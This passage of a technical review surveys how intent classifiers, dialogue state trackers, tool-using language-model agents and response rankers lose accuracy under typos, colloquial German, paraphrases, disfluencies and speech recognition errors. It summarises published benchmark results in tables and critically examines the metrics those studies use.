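The losses from synonyms are large enough to trust despite the small test sets. A loss of 19.8 points on 225 messages is about 45 errors. Differences of two or three points between the handwritten sets are much less reliable, because a single message changes the score by about half a point in the sets of around 200 and by a whole point in the smallest ones.

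### Colloquial German

Many users write differently from the training text without making mistakes. In southern Germany, for example, people commonly put an article before a personal name, and in some regions they put the family name first. *Exploring the Robustness of Task-oriented Dialogue Systems for Colloquial German Varieties* (Artemova, Blaschke and Plank, 2024) introduces such features into standard German with 18 rules that change grammar and word order but not spelling.

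Three of the rules turn "Spiele das Lied von Eddie Vinson" ("Play the song by Eddie Vinson") into "Tue das Lied vom Vinson Eddie spielen". After this change, a model predicted the intent as searching for a creative work instead of playing music, and labelled part of the singer's name as a contact from the user's address book.

The researchers trained six multilingual models on English requests and tested them on German requests from four collections. They also ran a smaller comparison in English, using 118 existing rules that convert Standard American English into Urban African American Vernacular English. The losses below are averages, in points.

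| Change to the test messages | Intent accuracy lost | Slot F1 lost |
|---|---|---|
| One German rule at a time | 0.33 | 2.79 |
| All 18 German rules | 4.62 | 21.60 |
| One English rule at a time | 0.10 | 9.87 |
| All 118 English rules | 2.48 | 49.37 |

The pattern is the same as for misspellings, and some slot errors have clear causes. When "Angela Merkel" became "Merkel Angela", the models often marked two people instead of one. When a rule replaced the preposition before a place, the models found the place but gave it the wrong label. When a rule added an auxiliary verb, they often labelled the verb as a slot.

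Each rule changes only some of the sentences, so the single-rule figures understate the effect on an affected message. The combined figures overstate the effect for most speakers, because a sentence that follows all the rules at once mixes features from different regions. Artemova and colleagues acknowledge that their rules don't reproduce any particular dialect. Two native speakers with a background in linguistics rated the naturalness of 200 altered sentences, covering every rule, on a five-point scale, and their average ratings were 3.92 and 4.63. They disagreed sharply about some constructions, which one of them hadn't known before the study.

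Much of the slot loss comes from the lack of German training data. Three of the four collections include German training messages. Models trained on those messages lost an average of 6.27 points on slots under all 18 rules, compared with about 21.4 for the English-trained models on the same three collections. The intent loss hardly changed. Models that have learned slots only in English seem to depend on word order and prepositions that colloquial German doesn't preserve, whereas standard German examples give them other clues.

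*Robustification of Multilingual Language Models to Real-world Noise in Crosslingual Zero-shot Settings* (2022), to which Sengupta, Krone and Mansour also contributed, found a similar weakness in Hindi. XLM-R, one of the models in the German study, had its lowest noisy slot F1 scores in Hindi, 42.86 on translated ATIS messages and 36.93 on translated SNIPS messages. These scores reflect both noise and the difficulty of moving from English to Hindi, so they don't measure the loss from noise alone.

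In the German results, the intent loss varied widely between collections. Averaged over the six models, the loss under all 18 rules was 0.4 points on the translated ATIS messages (18 intents), 4.2 on the general requests in xSID (16 intents), and 5.8 and 8.1 on two collections of voice-assistant requests, MASSIVE (60 intents) and MTOP (117 intents). Four collections can at most suggest that the loss grows with the number of intents, but such a link makes sense, since a changed sentence is more likely to be mistaken for something else when there are more intents to mistake it for.

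The models' robustness ranking depends on whether one measures the loss in points or as a percentage of the starting score. Artemova and colleagues describe mDeBERTa as one of the two most robust models. On MASSIVE, it lost 28.1 points of slot F1 under all the rules, more than any other model. But it started from 73.9, so it lost 38% of its score, while the much weaker DistilmBERT lost 19.3 points from 42.7, or 45%.

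### Language models without task training

All of these models learned their intents and slots from thousands of labelled examples. Developers can now instead give a general language model a list of intents and ask it to choose one. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, from July 2026, tested 41 models this way, all with freely downloadable weights and at most 9 billion parameters. None is close in size or ability to the strongest current models.

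The noise test used 500 English messages from MASSIVE. The collection covers 60 intents, from setting alarms to asking about the weather, and is based on an English collection of spoken requests (FitzGerald, Hench and colleagues, 2022). Each model labelled the messages unchanged, with random typos, with neighbouring words swapped, without punctuation and in lower case. The analysis covers the 28 models that labelled more than 30% of the unchanged messages correctly.

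Typos did by far the most damage, with published losses of 1.3 to 25.9 points. Word swaps lowered scores by 2.2 points on average and 6.4 at most. Removing punctuation made almost no difference, and lowercasing the messages made none for any of the 28 models.

The last result is uninformative. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, describe the MASSIVE messages as already clean and in lower case, so converting them to lower case changes nothing, and a model that always picks its most likely answer will give the same answer again. Putting every message in capitals would have been the useful test, because BERT's performance collapsed on SNIPS under that change.

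The paper describes the typo figures as losses in percentage points, but the four given for named models don't correspond to whole numbers of messages. Each of the 500 messages is worth 0.2 points, so a loss of 1.3 points would mean six and a half messages. All four figures do correspond to whole numbers of messages if they are relative losses.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Published typo loss | Matching number of messages lost | Implied accuracy with typos |
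|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 71.8% | 11.7 | 42 of 359 | 63.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 64.2% | 6.9 | 22 of 321 | 59.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 62.4% | 1.3 | 4 of 312 | 61.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 51.8% | 25.9 | 67 of 259 | 38.4% |

If that reading is right, the losses in points are 0.8, 4.4, 8.4 and 13.4, and the published range is narrower than it looks. Either way, there is still a roughly ninefold gap between Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the most accurate model on clean text, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

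The more robust model isn't necessarily the better choice for a developer. On the relative reading, Qwen2-7B-Instruct still labels more of the misspelled messages correctly (63.4% against 61.6%). If the published losses are in points, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct leads by 61.1% to 60.1%. Differences this small can't be settled with 500 messages. Even on clean messages, the five most accurate models, which scored between 68.6% and 71.8%, were statistically indistinguishable.

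The test also used only one random set of typos. With a different set, the net loss of 4 messages could easily have been zero or a dozen, so Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct may not be the most robust of the 28. But the gap between 4 messages and 42 is probably too wide to be due to chance.

The largest loss may be partly due to the answer format, which required every model to produce the exact name of an intent within 20 tokens. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained to reason before it answers, scored zero on clean messages because it used all 20 tokens to reason. The 7-billion-parameter version had the same kind of training, so it may have reached the limit on some of its 67 lost messages. The study counted unusable answers as errors and didn't report them separately.

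### Small average losses, fragile decisions

Brom and Weigang also tested typos on MASSIVE, but with 1,000 messages per language and different models, which makes their study a useful check. They studied typed decision models, which take a message and a list of options described in words, and return a probability for each option instead of writing out an answer. Jev is a commercial model of this kind, and Laya is one with open weights.

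On a task with about 60 intents, typing errors in 10% of the words lowered Jev's accuracy on English messages from 96.1% to 94.7%. Accuracy fell from 97.3% to 94.9% for a version of Laya trained on MASSIVE examples, and from 81.6% to 75.2% for the version without that training. Swapping neighbouring words had almost no effect on accuracy, consistent with its small effect on the 41 language models.

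Even a loss that small can break a system that relies on the model's confidence. A company might let the software act on its own only when the model's probability exceeds some threshold, and pass everything else to a person. The threshold is chosen so that at least 95% of the automated decisions are right. Brom and Weigang chose such thresholds repeatedly from random samples of 1,000 clean English messages. On other clean messages, the thresholds met the 95% target essentially every time, for both Jev and the trained version of Laya. They then added typos, swapped words and removed punctuation. Jev's overall accuracy dropped by only 1.3 points, but 75% of its thresholds no longer met the target. For the trained version of Laya, 97% of the thresholds missed it. Some of the new errors had high confidence, so they passed the threshold.

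A badly placed typo can also change a decision more easily than the averages suggest. Brom and Weigang ran a worst-case search that tried different typos and kept the one that most reduced the probability of the original answer. One typo chosen this way changed the trained Laya's answer for 27.5% of 200 Portuguese messages, and three changed it for 77.5%. Results in English were similar. The model classified "open temperature" as a weather query with a probability of 0.9993, but classified "open temprature" as a request to play music.

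Among the answers that changed, the median probability before the typo was 0.9999. A developer therefore can't use a high probability on a clean message as evidence that the answer will stay the same if the message is misspelled.

### Typos across tasks and languages

Choosing a label seems less sensitive to typos than some other language model tasks. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 18 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families in 12 languages in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*. They generated typos based on each language's keyboard layout, placed them more often in longer words and left numbers unchanged. They swapped two letters only if a touch typist would type them with different hands. People judged 10 of 15 English sentences with these typos to be natural, compared with about 5 of 15 with unconstrained random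 edits.

The tested task closest to intent classification was XNLI, in which a model labels a pair of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Typos in 10% of the words left the Qwen models' XNLI scores almost unchanged, and even typos in 70% of the words lowered the OLMo models' scores by less than 10 points. On school mathematics problems, the Qwen models' scores fell from about 40% on clean text to about 27% at the highest typo rate. Zhao and colleagues conclude that models can often infer the meaning of a noisy sentence well enough to classify it, but that errors disrupt multi-step reasoning.

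The contrast is partly an effect of the scale. Guessing gives 33% on XNLI and close to zero on mathematics, so an XNLI score has much less room to fall. When the typo rate rose from 10% to 70%, one Gemma model with 4 billion parameters lost 12.6 points on XNLI, falling from 55.8% to 43.2%, and 15.0 points on mathematics, falling from 53.8% to 38.8%. The losses are similar in points, but the model lost more than half of its margin over guessing on XNLI and only 28% on mathematics. With 60 intents, guessing gives less than 2%, so it does little to limit how far an intent score can fall.

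With errors in 70% of the words, the same model solved 38.8% of the mathematics problems when the typos followed the keyboard layout, but only 12.0% when they were unconstrained. On XNLI the difference was 2.5 points, and at a typo rate of 10% there was almost none. The random edits in the July 2026 test of 41 models therefore probably didn't exaggerate the losses in intent accuracy by much.

Larger models were somewhat more robust, though not in every family. With typos in 10% of the words, the smallest Gemma model lost 9.9% of its average score across all tasks and the largest lost 3.7%. For Qwen, the smallest and largest models both lost 5.7%, and the one in between lost 8.2%. Training the models to follow instructions raised their scores on clean text but didn't make them more robust. Adding more worked examples to the prompt didn't make them more robust either.

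In some cases, language made a larger difference than model size. At the 10% typo rate, the Qwen models lost 5.6% of their average score in English but 17.5% in Bengali. The Gemma models scored slightly higher with typos than without in English, but lost 11.9% in Russian. Zhao and colleagues attribute the differences to how much text in each language the models were trained on and how familiar they were with its script. Only the second explanation fits Russian, since training text in Russian is plentiful.

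## Dialogue acts and user goals tracked over several turns

Users often spread a request over several messages. A user might write "book a flight from San Jose to NYC", then "Friday", then "sorry, I meant Saturday". A system can misread the newest message or carry an earlier misreading forward in its record of what the user wants. Measured performance losses are much larger for the record than for the newest message, partly because a single wrong value makes the whole record count as wrong.

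### Reading the newest message

Liu, Takanobu and colleagues built LAUG, a toolkit that adds four kinds of noise to recorded dialogues. The models they tested had to turn the user's newest message into dialogue acts, which combine a domain, an intent, a slot and a value. For example, "I want to go to Cambridge" becomes "attraction, inform, destination = Cambridge". The models could also read the two previous messages.

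Most of the results come from MultiWOZ, a collection of written conversations in which people look for trains, hotels, restaurants and other services in Cambridge, England. It has 8,438 training dialogues and 1,000 test dialogues. The researchers altered the user's messages in four ways:

- **Word changes.** A program replaced words with synonyms, or inserted, deleted or swapped them, without touching the slot values. It also replaced some slot values with new ones and updated the labels.
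- **Paraphrases.** A language model wrote a new message from the dialogue acts, which changed 74% of the words.
- **Disfluency.** A program added hesitations, repetitions, false starts and self-corrections, based on recordings of real telephone conversations.
- **Speech recognition errors.** One program read the messages aloud and another transcribed them.

Annotators checked samples of all four kinds and found nearly all the labels correct. These are the F1 scores of five models trained only on the original dialogues.

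| Model | Clean | Word changes | Paraphrases | Disfluency | Speech recognition errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 93.40 | 90.96 | 88.51 | 85.98 | 82.35 |
| ToD-BERT (BERT with extra training on dialogues) | 93.28 | 91.27 | 88.95 | 87.18 | 81.16 |
| MILU (an older network) | 91.33 | 88.26 | 87.20 | 83.67 | 77.98 |
| GPT-2 | 91.53 | 85.35 | 88.23 | 84.33 | 80.74 |
| CopyNet (an older network) | 90.97 | 85.25 | 87.40 | 77.66 | 71.06 |

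On Frames, a smaller dataset with 1,095 training dialogues, average losses were similar (6.0 to 7.7 points), although clean scores were only 68 to 81.

BERT, ToD-BERT and MILU label the words of the message, while GPT-2 and CopyNet write out the dialogue acts as text. Liu, Takanobu and colleagues conclude that the labelling models are more robust. This is true for word changes, which lower the labelling models' scores by 2 to 3 points and the text-writing models' scores by about 6. But paraphrases lower the text-writing models' scores slightly less (3.3 and 3.6 points, compared with 4.1 to 4.9). One likely reason for the difference is that the word changes include unfamiliar slot values, which a text-writing model has to reproduce but a labelling model only has to mark in the message.

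To separate the effects of the word changes, the researchers left out insertion, deletion, swapping, synonyms and new slot values one at a time. BERT's score rose each time by a reported 0.41 to 0.54 points, although subtracting the main score of 90.96 from the new scores gives only 0.24 to 0.37. Small losses are unsurprising because most of these operations leave the city names and times intact.

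Self-corrections did much more harm, accounting for 5.1 of the 7.4 points that BERT lost to disfluency. Hesitations such as "um" accounted for 2.1, and repetitions and false starts for almost nothing. In one example, the user wants to arrive in "King's College sorry, i mean Cambridge". BERT and GPT-2 both gave King's College as the destination, MILU gave "king", and CopyNet gave no destination. The models had been trained on written messages, which rarely name a place and then correct it.

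The scores understate how much speech recognition errors would harm a real booking. When the recogniser turned "Leicester" into "lester", the researchers changed the right answer to "lester" too. A model that returned "lester" therefore got full credit, although a search for trains from "lester" might find nothing. They also dropped values from the labels if the recogniser had garbled them too badly to match. The test measures whether a model can find the words that refer to a place or time, not whether the system would book the right train.

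### Synthetic noise and real speech

In the LAUG study, BERT's F1 was only 65.22 on 240 real spoken requests, which speakers recorded on their own computers with whatever background noise there was. The researchers checked BERT's faulty outputs by hand. Of 48 cases, 21 involved unfamiliar wording, 14 involved features of speech and 12 involved noise such as recognition errors, with some cases counted more than once.

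The order is different in the synthetic tests, where paraphrases reduced BERT's performance less than half as much as speech recognition errors did. The paraphrases came from a language model trained on MultiWOZ, so they probably resembled BERT's training messages, even though most of the words were different. Real users were less predictable, and BERT detected no dialogue act when one asked "How much should I pay for the train ticket?", a clear question without errors.

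Tests of goal tracking support the idea that unfamiliar conversations can do more harm than recognition errors. In *How Robust r u?*, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2021) recorded 107 spoken conversations about visiting San Francisco and used them to test TripPy, a BERT-based tracker trained on MultiWOZ, a set of written dialogues about Cambridge. TripPy's joint goal accuracy was 54.27% on MultiWOZ and 0.43% on the recordings, where it tracked the full goal correctly in about 4 of 936 turns.

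TripPy's F1 for slot values fell from 90.80 on MultiWOZ to 43.17 on the recognised speech, where about 24% of the words were wrong. With error-free transcripts typed by people, it was 48.61, so recognition errors in the users' speech account for only about 5 of the 48 points lost. The rest of the loss comes from the other changes, including the city, its hotels and restaurants, and the way people talk.

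Comparing written and spoken versions of the same conversations gives a better estimate of how much speech recognition reduces accuracy. *Speech Aware Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC11)* (2022) describes a spoken version of MultiWOZ made for a research competition. A tracker trained on written text had a joint goal accuracy of 58.1% on the written dialogues and 47.2% on the transcribed speech.

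This loss of 10.9 points may understate the effect of recognition errors, because many slot values in the evaluation dialogues also appear in the training dialogues. A tracker that has memorised "Leicester" may output it even when the recogniser has garbled the name. The organisers noticed this overlap and redesigned the evaluation sets because of it. *Are cascade dialogue state tracking models speaking out of turn* (2023) similarly found that most of the loss from speech falls on slots whose values don't come from a fixed list.

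Synthetic tests keep the conversations the same, so they are better at comparing kinds of noise than at predicting how a system will perform with real users.

### The same noise in a tracking test

*Know Thy Strengths* (Cho, Sankar and colleagues, 2021) tests dialogue state tracking with LAUG's paraphrases and disfluencies. It counts a record as consistently correct only if the tracker gets it right both before and after the input is changed, so gains on some records can't cancel out losses on others.

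TripPy had the highest joint goal accuracy on clean dialogues, at 62.3%, but only 36.2% of its records were correct both before and after paraphrasing, and 27.7% both before and after disfluencies were added. SOLOIST, which writes the record out as text, had a lower accuracy on clean dialogues, at 54.8%, but the corresponding figures were higher, at 44.5% and 38.5%. SOLOIST kept about 81% of its correct records after paraphrasing, compared with about 58% for TripPy.

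The order reversed when the researchers scrambled the letters of names, so that a user might want to leave from "mbadgceir". TripPy's consistent score was 16.5%, against 10.7% for SOLOIST. TripPy copies names from the conversation, whereas trackers that generate text sometimes substitute a name from their training data. A developer's choice between the two therefore depends on whether users are more likely to phrase requests in unexpected ways or to mention names that were not in the training data.

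### Typos after only 50 training dialogues

Peng and colleagues designed the RADDLE benchmark for systems with little training data. Each model learned from 50 dialogues in each of four domains (attractions, trains, hotels and restaurants). Crowdworkers then rewrote the users' test messages in four ways: as paraphrases, with typos, in fewer words and with unnecessary words. The typo versions also contain chat abbreviations, as in "Plz tell me addr and postcode of that college." The instructions were to keep slot values unchanged.

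A fifth test set contains simulated speech with 30% of the words wrong. The table shows joint goal accuracy for SOLOIST and GPT-2, along with SOLOIST's Combined score, which covers task completion and wording.

| Test messages | SOLOIST, joint goal accuracy | GPT-2, joint goal accuracy | SOLOIST, Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 53.17 | 40.52 | 76.13 |
| Paraphrased | 40.27 | 31.36 | 64.89 |
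| Wordy | 38.21 | 30.40 | 65.71 |
| Shortened | 37.18 | 28.82 | 63.61 |
| Speech recognition errors | 36.81 | 31.41 | 70.48 |
| Typos | 22.73 | 22.31 | 57.77 |

Typos did the most damage, lowering SOLOIST's joint goal accuracy by more than 30 points. SOLOIST is similar to GPT-2 but has additional training on a large number of dialogues. That training gave it a 12.7-point lead over GPT-2 on clean messages but only a 0.4-point lead on messages with typos, so it evidently didn't teach SOLOIST to cope with misspellings.

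These losses are much larger than those of the single-message models in the previous section, where misspellings lowered slot F1 by 5 to 9 points. The conditions were harsher here because the models had only 50 dialogues per domain to learn from, every message was noisy, and a single wrong value made the whole record count as wrong. Some workers may also have misspelled slot values despite their instructions.

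Peng and colleagues also ran SOLOIST on a mixture in which 80% of the test examples had typos. Averaged over the four domains, Success, which measures task completion, fell from 56.5% to 35.3%, while BLEU fell only from 11.9 to 10.7. The researchers conclude that goal tracking is the weak point and that writing the reply is fairly robust. The first conclusion is well supported, but the small drop in BLEU is weak evidence for the second, because BLEU measures only word overlap.

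Joint goal accuracy isn't a reliable guide to task completion either. In the train domain, the same mixture reduced joint goal accuracy from 60.5% to 19.4%, but Success fell only from 68.2% to 61.1%. For attractions, joint goal accuracy fell less, from 56.1% to 29.1%, yet Success dropped from 61% to 33%. Many of the wrong values in the train records may not have affected the outcome, or the Success measure may be too lenient for trains.

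### How errors build up

An error in an early message can affect every later record. Suppose that each message has a 10% chance of being noisy, independently of the others. After *t* turns, the chance that at least one noisy message lies behind the record is:

$$1 - 0.9^t$$

If each message independently has a 10% chance of being noisy, the chance that a conversation has included at least one noisy message is 10% after the first turn, 27% after the third and 47% after the sixth. The average over six turns is about 30%, so if a tracker never recovered from a noisy message, noise could spoil up to about 30% of its records.

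Peng and colleagues tested SOLOIST with typos in 10% of the test examples, and the loss exceeded the maximum from this calculation. Joint goal accuracy averaged over the four domains fell from 53.2% to 32.8%, a loss of 20.4 points. Even if every record that followed a typo became wrong, the loss should have been about 30% of 53.2, or 16 points. A more realistic estimate is 9 points, because SOLOIST still got 22.7% of its records right when every message had typos.

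The 10% mixture produced about two thirds of the loss seen with typos in every message. Error build-up could explain this only if the conversations had about 25 user messages, but MultiWOZ dialogues average about 7. The other three kinds of rewriting show almost the same proportion, 63% to 67%, which suggests that the cause is how RADDLE assembled the mixtures. Build-up would account for the results if nearly 30% of the messages had been noisy. RADDLE's results at 10% are therefore not a good measure of how quickly errors build up.

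*Improving Dialogue State Tracking through Combinatorial Search for In-Context Examples* (Pyun, Park and Jo, 2025) sorts the errors that GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 3 made on clean dialogues. Each model updated its own previous record after every message, and errors carried over from earlier turns were significantly more common than new ones. Overlooked values, especially names, did the most lasting damage. For example, a model might fail to record a restaurant because it didn't recognise the user's reply as a confirmation.

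The survey *Do you follow me?* (2022) describes joint goal accuracy as potentially too harsh because it counts a carried-over error again at every later turn. The survey also mentions flexible goal accuracy, a newer measure that is more tolerant of errors from earlier turns.

### Which errors stop a booking

In *Investigation of Language Understanding Impact for Reinforcement Learning Based Dialogue Systems*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2017) measured how errors affect the final result of a dialogue. Their system sold cinema tickets to a simulated user, a program with a fixed goal such as two tickets for a certain film at a certain time. A booking succeeded only if it met all the user's requirements. The researchers put errors directly into the output of the language understanding module instead of adding noise to the text, which let them control the type and number of errors exactly.

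They compared handwritten rules for choosing the system's next action with a method that learned by trial and error from simulated conversations with the same error rate.

| Error rate for intents and slots | Bookings completed, learned system | Bookings completed, handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91% | 41% |
| 10% | 79% | 21% |
| 20% | 76% | 12% |

At the highest error rate, the learned system made about a sixth fewer successful bookings, a 15-point drop in its success rate, while the rule-based system made about 70% fewer. Li and colleagues found that the learned system limited this loss partly by asking users to confirm details, which made conversations slightly longer.

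Slot errors did more harm than intent errors. Raising the intent error rate from 0% to 20% only slightly affected the learned system, and it hardly mattered whether the wrong intent was similar to the right one. Raising the slot error rate by the same amount clearly reduced the number of completed bookings.

The most harmful slot error was a wrong value in the right slot, such as the wrong film title. Missing a slot entirely, or getting both the slot and its value wrong, did less harm. This is probably because the system can detect an empty slot and ask about it, but a wrong film title looks like any other, so the system searches for that film and may sell the user a ticket to it.

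The simulation is old and simple, and its errors were random, whereas a real system may get the same name wrong every time the user repeats it. But the result helps to interpret the later tests. Slot F1 usually counts a wrong value as both an invented slot and a missed one, but it doesn't distinguish a booking that needs another question from one that goes to the wrong place. BERT's errors on self-corrections, for instance, often put a plausible but wrong destination in the right slot.

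### Corrections in current language models

A general language model can work directly from the conversation without keeping a separate record. *Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026) tested how eight such models handle a change of mind, for example when a user asks for one date and then another. The conversations came in pairs that mentioned the same two values and differed only in a final cue about which one was valid. A model passed a pair if it chose correctly in both conversations. The pass rate ranged from 2.7% for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to 72.1% for a Llama model with 70 billion. Random guessing would give 25%, so the Qwen model must usually have chosen the same value regardless of the cue.

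After a user replaces a value, the old one continues to influence the model. Dokme and Heck blocked models from reading the first mention of a value and measured how much this shifted their preference between the two values. On average, the effect was 43% as large for a replaced value as for one that was still valid. Four turns after a change, four of the eight models depended more on the mention of the old value than on the mention of the new one. These conversations contained no typos or recognition errors, but the finding suggests that when a system misrecognizes a city and the user corrects it, the wrong city may still affect later actions.

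Sometimes a model has the right information but doesn't use it. The Qwen model left 687 required details out of its database queries. In 197 of these cases, tests of its internal state indicated that it had registered the slot and didn't favour a wrong value. A tracker that writes out its record would at least let a developer see whether the record contained the detail.

Models that operate software tools can also be thrown off by noise in the tools' results. *AgentNoiseBench* tested customer-service tasks in which models talk to a simulated user and call tools such as a booking database. Averaged over the published results, the models completed 64% of the tasks without noise, 56% with noisy user messages and 42% with noisy tool results. The user noise consisted of vague, contradictory or irrelevant instructions, not misspellings. A strong language model designed this noise to be as harmful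 as possible while keeping the tasks solvable, so ordinary users would probably cause smaller losses.

Noise also hurt most models more in the middle of a task than near the beginning or end. The researchers suggest that models are more cautious early on and have few choices left by the end. In the middle, a model is already building on earlier information and may add a false detail to it.

### Missing, extra and wrong information

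*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, October 2026), the newest test in this area, separates the sources of noise further. It alters one of four inputs to a language model at a time: the user's message, the written procedure for the task, the context carried over from earlier conversation, or the descriptions of the available tools. Each alteration removes necessary information, adds irrelevant information or introduces errors, which gives 12 combinations.

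The errors in users' messages include typos, words that sound alike and self-corrections, so they overlap with the older tests. A separate language model checked that each altered task kept its original goal and was still solvable. If the researchers had removed something essential, the simulated user supplied it only if the model being tested asked.

Ten models attempted 25 tasks from each of two collections. APEX-Agents contains professional work in banking, consulting and law, and gives partial credit. Toolathlon contains long tasks in ordinary software and counts only complete success. Each model attempted every task once unchanged and once with each of the 12 alterations, so its altered score on each collection is based on 300 attempts.

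| Model | APEX-Agents, clean | APEX-Agents, altered | Toolathlon, clean | Toolathlon, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 34.0 | 29.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 68.2 | 32.0 | 28.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 | 32.0 | 24.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 28.0 | 21.4 |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 32.0 | 23.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 | 52.3 | 16.0 | 7.1 |
| Average of all ten models | 70.3 | 55.0 | 25.0 | 18.4 |

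All ten models lost points on both collections, with an average relative loss of 21.8% on APEX-Agents and 26.4% on Toolathlon. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the best clean score on APEX-Agents but lost 41 points, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a clean score 4 points lower and lost fewer than 4. More capable models tended to lose less, but the relationship was weak and not statistically significant.

The relative losses on Toolathlon are imprecise because each clean score comes from only 25 attempts. GLM-5.2 completed 4 of the 25 unaltered tasks, and its published loss is 55.6%. If it had completed 3, the loss would have been about 41%. The researchers used only the 25 tasks, out of 79, for which they could finish all the runs within their computing budget, so the selection may not be representative.

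The most harmful alteration differed between the two benchmarks. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's message did far more damage than any other alteration. On APEX-Agents, errors in the written procedure were the most harmful, but several other alterations were nearly as bad. A model can often work out what "flite" means, but it can't work out a date the user never gave. When information is missing, the right response is to ask for it, as it was for the cinema system in 2017.

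The models may not detect when they need to ask for clarification. Xu and colleagues examined 30 cases in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed the original task but failed the altered one. In 27, it never flagged a possible problem. In 13, its first error was to accept a false value and use it in later work. The model had only one attempt at each version, so some of these failures may be due to chance. Only 10 of the 30 cases come from APEX-Agents, so most of the model's 41-point loss there must have come from attempts outside this sample, probably ones that earned partial credit.

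One APEX-Agents task shows how a gap in the earlier conversation can lead to a wrong answer. The user asked how much value an acquisition would add. To calculate this, the model had to subtract the target company's price multiple (4.5) from the buyer's (17.1) and multiply the difference by the target's earnings of $466 million. The researchers deleted the buyer's multiple from the carried-over notes, but it still appeared twice in a slide deck that the model could open. The model searched the deck only for the earnings figure, multiplied it by 4.5 and reported $2,097 million instead of $5,871.6 million.

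## Choosing a response from a list of candidates

A response ranker only has to score the true reply above the others on its list, so it can often tolerate noise that would corrupt a booking record. In the most detailed test of such models, typos usually reduced performance only slightly, while removing the early turns of a conversation reduced it much more. Typos do far more damage when a system uses a short question to search millions of texts, as many current chatbots do to find the documents they answer from.

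### How a bi-encoder ranks replies

The bi-encoder built by Humeau and colleagues contains two copies of BERT, one for conversations and one for replies. They start out identical, and training then changes each one separately. Ranking takes three steps:

1. The first network reads the conversation and, as in intent classification, the system keeps only the vector of the marker at the start. Its 768 numbers have to summarise the whole conversation.
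2. The second network does the same for every reply, usually in advance.
3. The system takes the dot product of the conversation's vector with each reply's vector, by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the results. The reply with the highest total ranks first.

As a made-up example, suppose the flight request becomes the vector (1, 1), the reply "What day are you leaving?" becomes (3, 1) and "Try restarting the router" becomes (−1, 2). The replies score 4 and 1, so the right one ranks first. If a misspelling moves the request to (0.5, 1), the scores are 2.5 and 1.5, and the right reply still ranks first. If it moves the request to (0.2, 1), the scores are 1.6 and 1.8, and the router reply ranks first. Noise therefore lowers Recall@1 only when it moves the conversation's vector far enough for a wrong reply to score higher than the right one.

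During training, the model learns to score each conversation's true reply above replies taken from other conversations. If the training text is clean, this does not directly teach the model to give a misspelled conversation the same vector as a correctly spelled one.

### What the poly-encoder changes

A poly-encoder produces its several summaries of the conversation with *m* additional learned vectors, called codes. Each code $c_i$ produces a weighted average of the conversation's token vectors $h_1, \dots, h_N$:

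$$y^i = \sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j h_j, \qquad (w_1, \dots, w_N) = \mathrm{softmax}(c_i \cdot h_1, \dots, c_i \cdot h_N)$$

The softmax function turns the dot products into positive weights that add up to 1. For each reply, the model uses these weights to average the *m* summaries, so the summaries that best match the reply's vector count most. The reply's score is the dot product of this average with the reply's vector.

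The conversation can have a different final vector for each candidate reply. For example, one summary of the conversation might mostly reflect dates and another destinations, so the vector for a reply about dates could draw on the first. The learned codes need not separate topics this clearly.

The additional step adds little time. On a graphics processor, the bi-encoder scored 100,000 replies in 22 milliseconds, and a poly-encoder with 360 codes took 88 milliseconds. Humeau and colleagues estimated that a cross-encoder would need over four minutes because it has to process the conversation again with every reply.

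A single misspelling can affect every summary a poly-encoder produces, because BERT mixes information between tokens before the codes average them. Using several summaries may therefore not help the model cope with typos, even if a damaged token affects some summaries more than others.

### Five kinds of noise on four datasets

Poddar and colleagues trained BERT-based bi-encoders on clean conversations, then added noise to the test conversations but not to the candidate replies. The Ubuntu V2 and Ubuntu DSTC7 datasets contain technical-support chats. In Advising, students ask which university courses to take, and in Taskmaster, people buy cinema tickets. The table gives Recall@1 as a percentage, averaged over three training runs.

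| Test conversations | Ubuntu V2 | Ubuntu DSTC7 | Advising | Taskmaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance level (number of candidates) | 10 (10) | 1 (100) | 1 (100) | 2 (51) |
| Clean | 82.8 | 56.7 | 21.1 | 87.8 |
| Early turns truncated | 69.0 | 42.3 | 18.4 | 76.5 |
| 30% of words deleted | 69.6 | 52.3 | 15.5 | 79.5 |
| 30% of words reordered | 79.6 | 47.9 | 14.8 | 76.5 |
| Typos | 80.8 | 48.0 | 18.3 | 87.6 |
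| 30% of words replaced by synonyms | 79.6 | 51.6 | 19.6 | 84.6 |

These are the losses in points, with the relative loss in brackets.

| Noise | Ubuntu V2 | Ubuntu DSTC7 | Advising | Taskmaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | 13.8 (17%) | 14.4 (25%) | 2.7 (13%) | 11.3 (13%) |
| Deletion | 13.2 (16%) | 4.4 (8%) | 5.6 (27%) | 8.3 (9%) |
| Reordering | 3.2 (4%) | 8.8 (16%) | 6.3 (30%) | 11.3 (13%) |
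| Typos | 2.0 (2%) | 8.7 (15%) | 2.8 (13%) | 0.2 (0.2%) |
| Synonyms | 3.2 (4%) | 5.1 (9%) | 1.5 (7%) | 3.2 (4%) |

Truncation lowers the ranker's score on Advising by 13% in relative terms, the same as on Taskmaster. The absolute drop is small because the ranker scores only 21.1% on clean input. That low score may be partly due to missing information, because the researchers left out the student profiles that come with the dataset.

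The Advising test set also has only 500 conversations. The 1.5-point loss from synonyms is about 8 conversations and could easily be due to chance. The 6.3-point loss from reordering is about 32 conversations, which is harder to attribute to chance.

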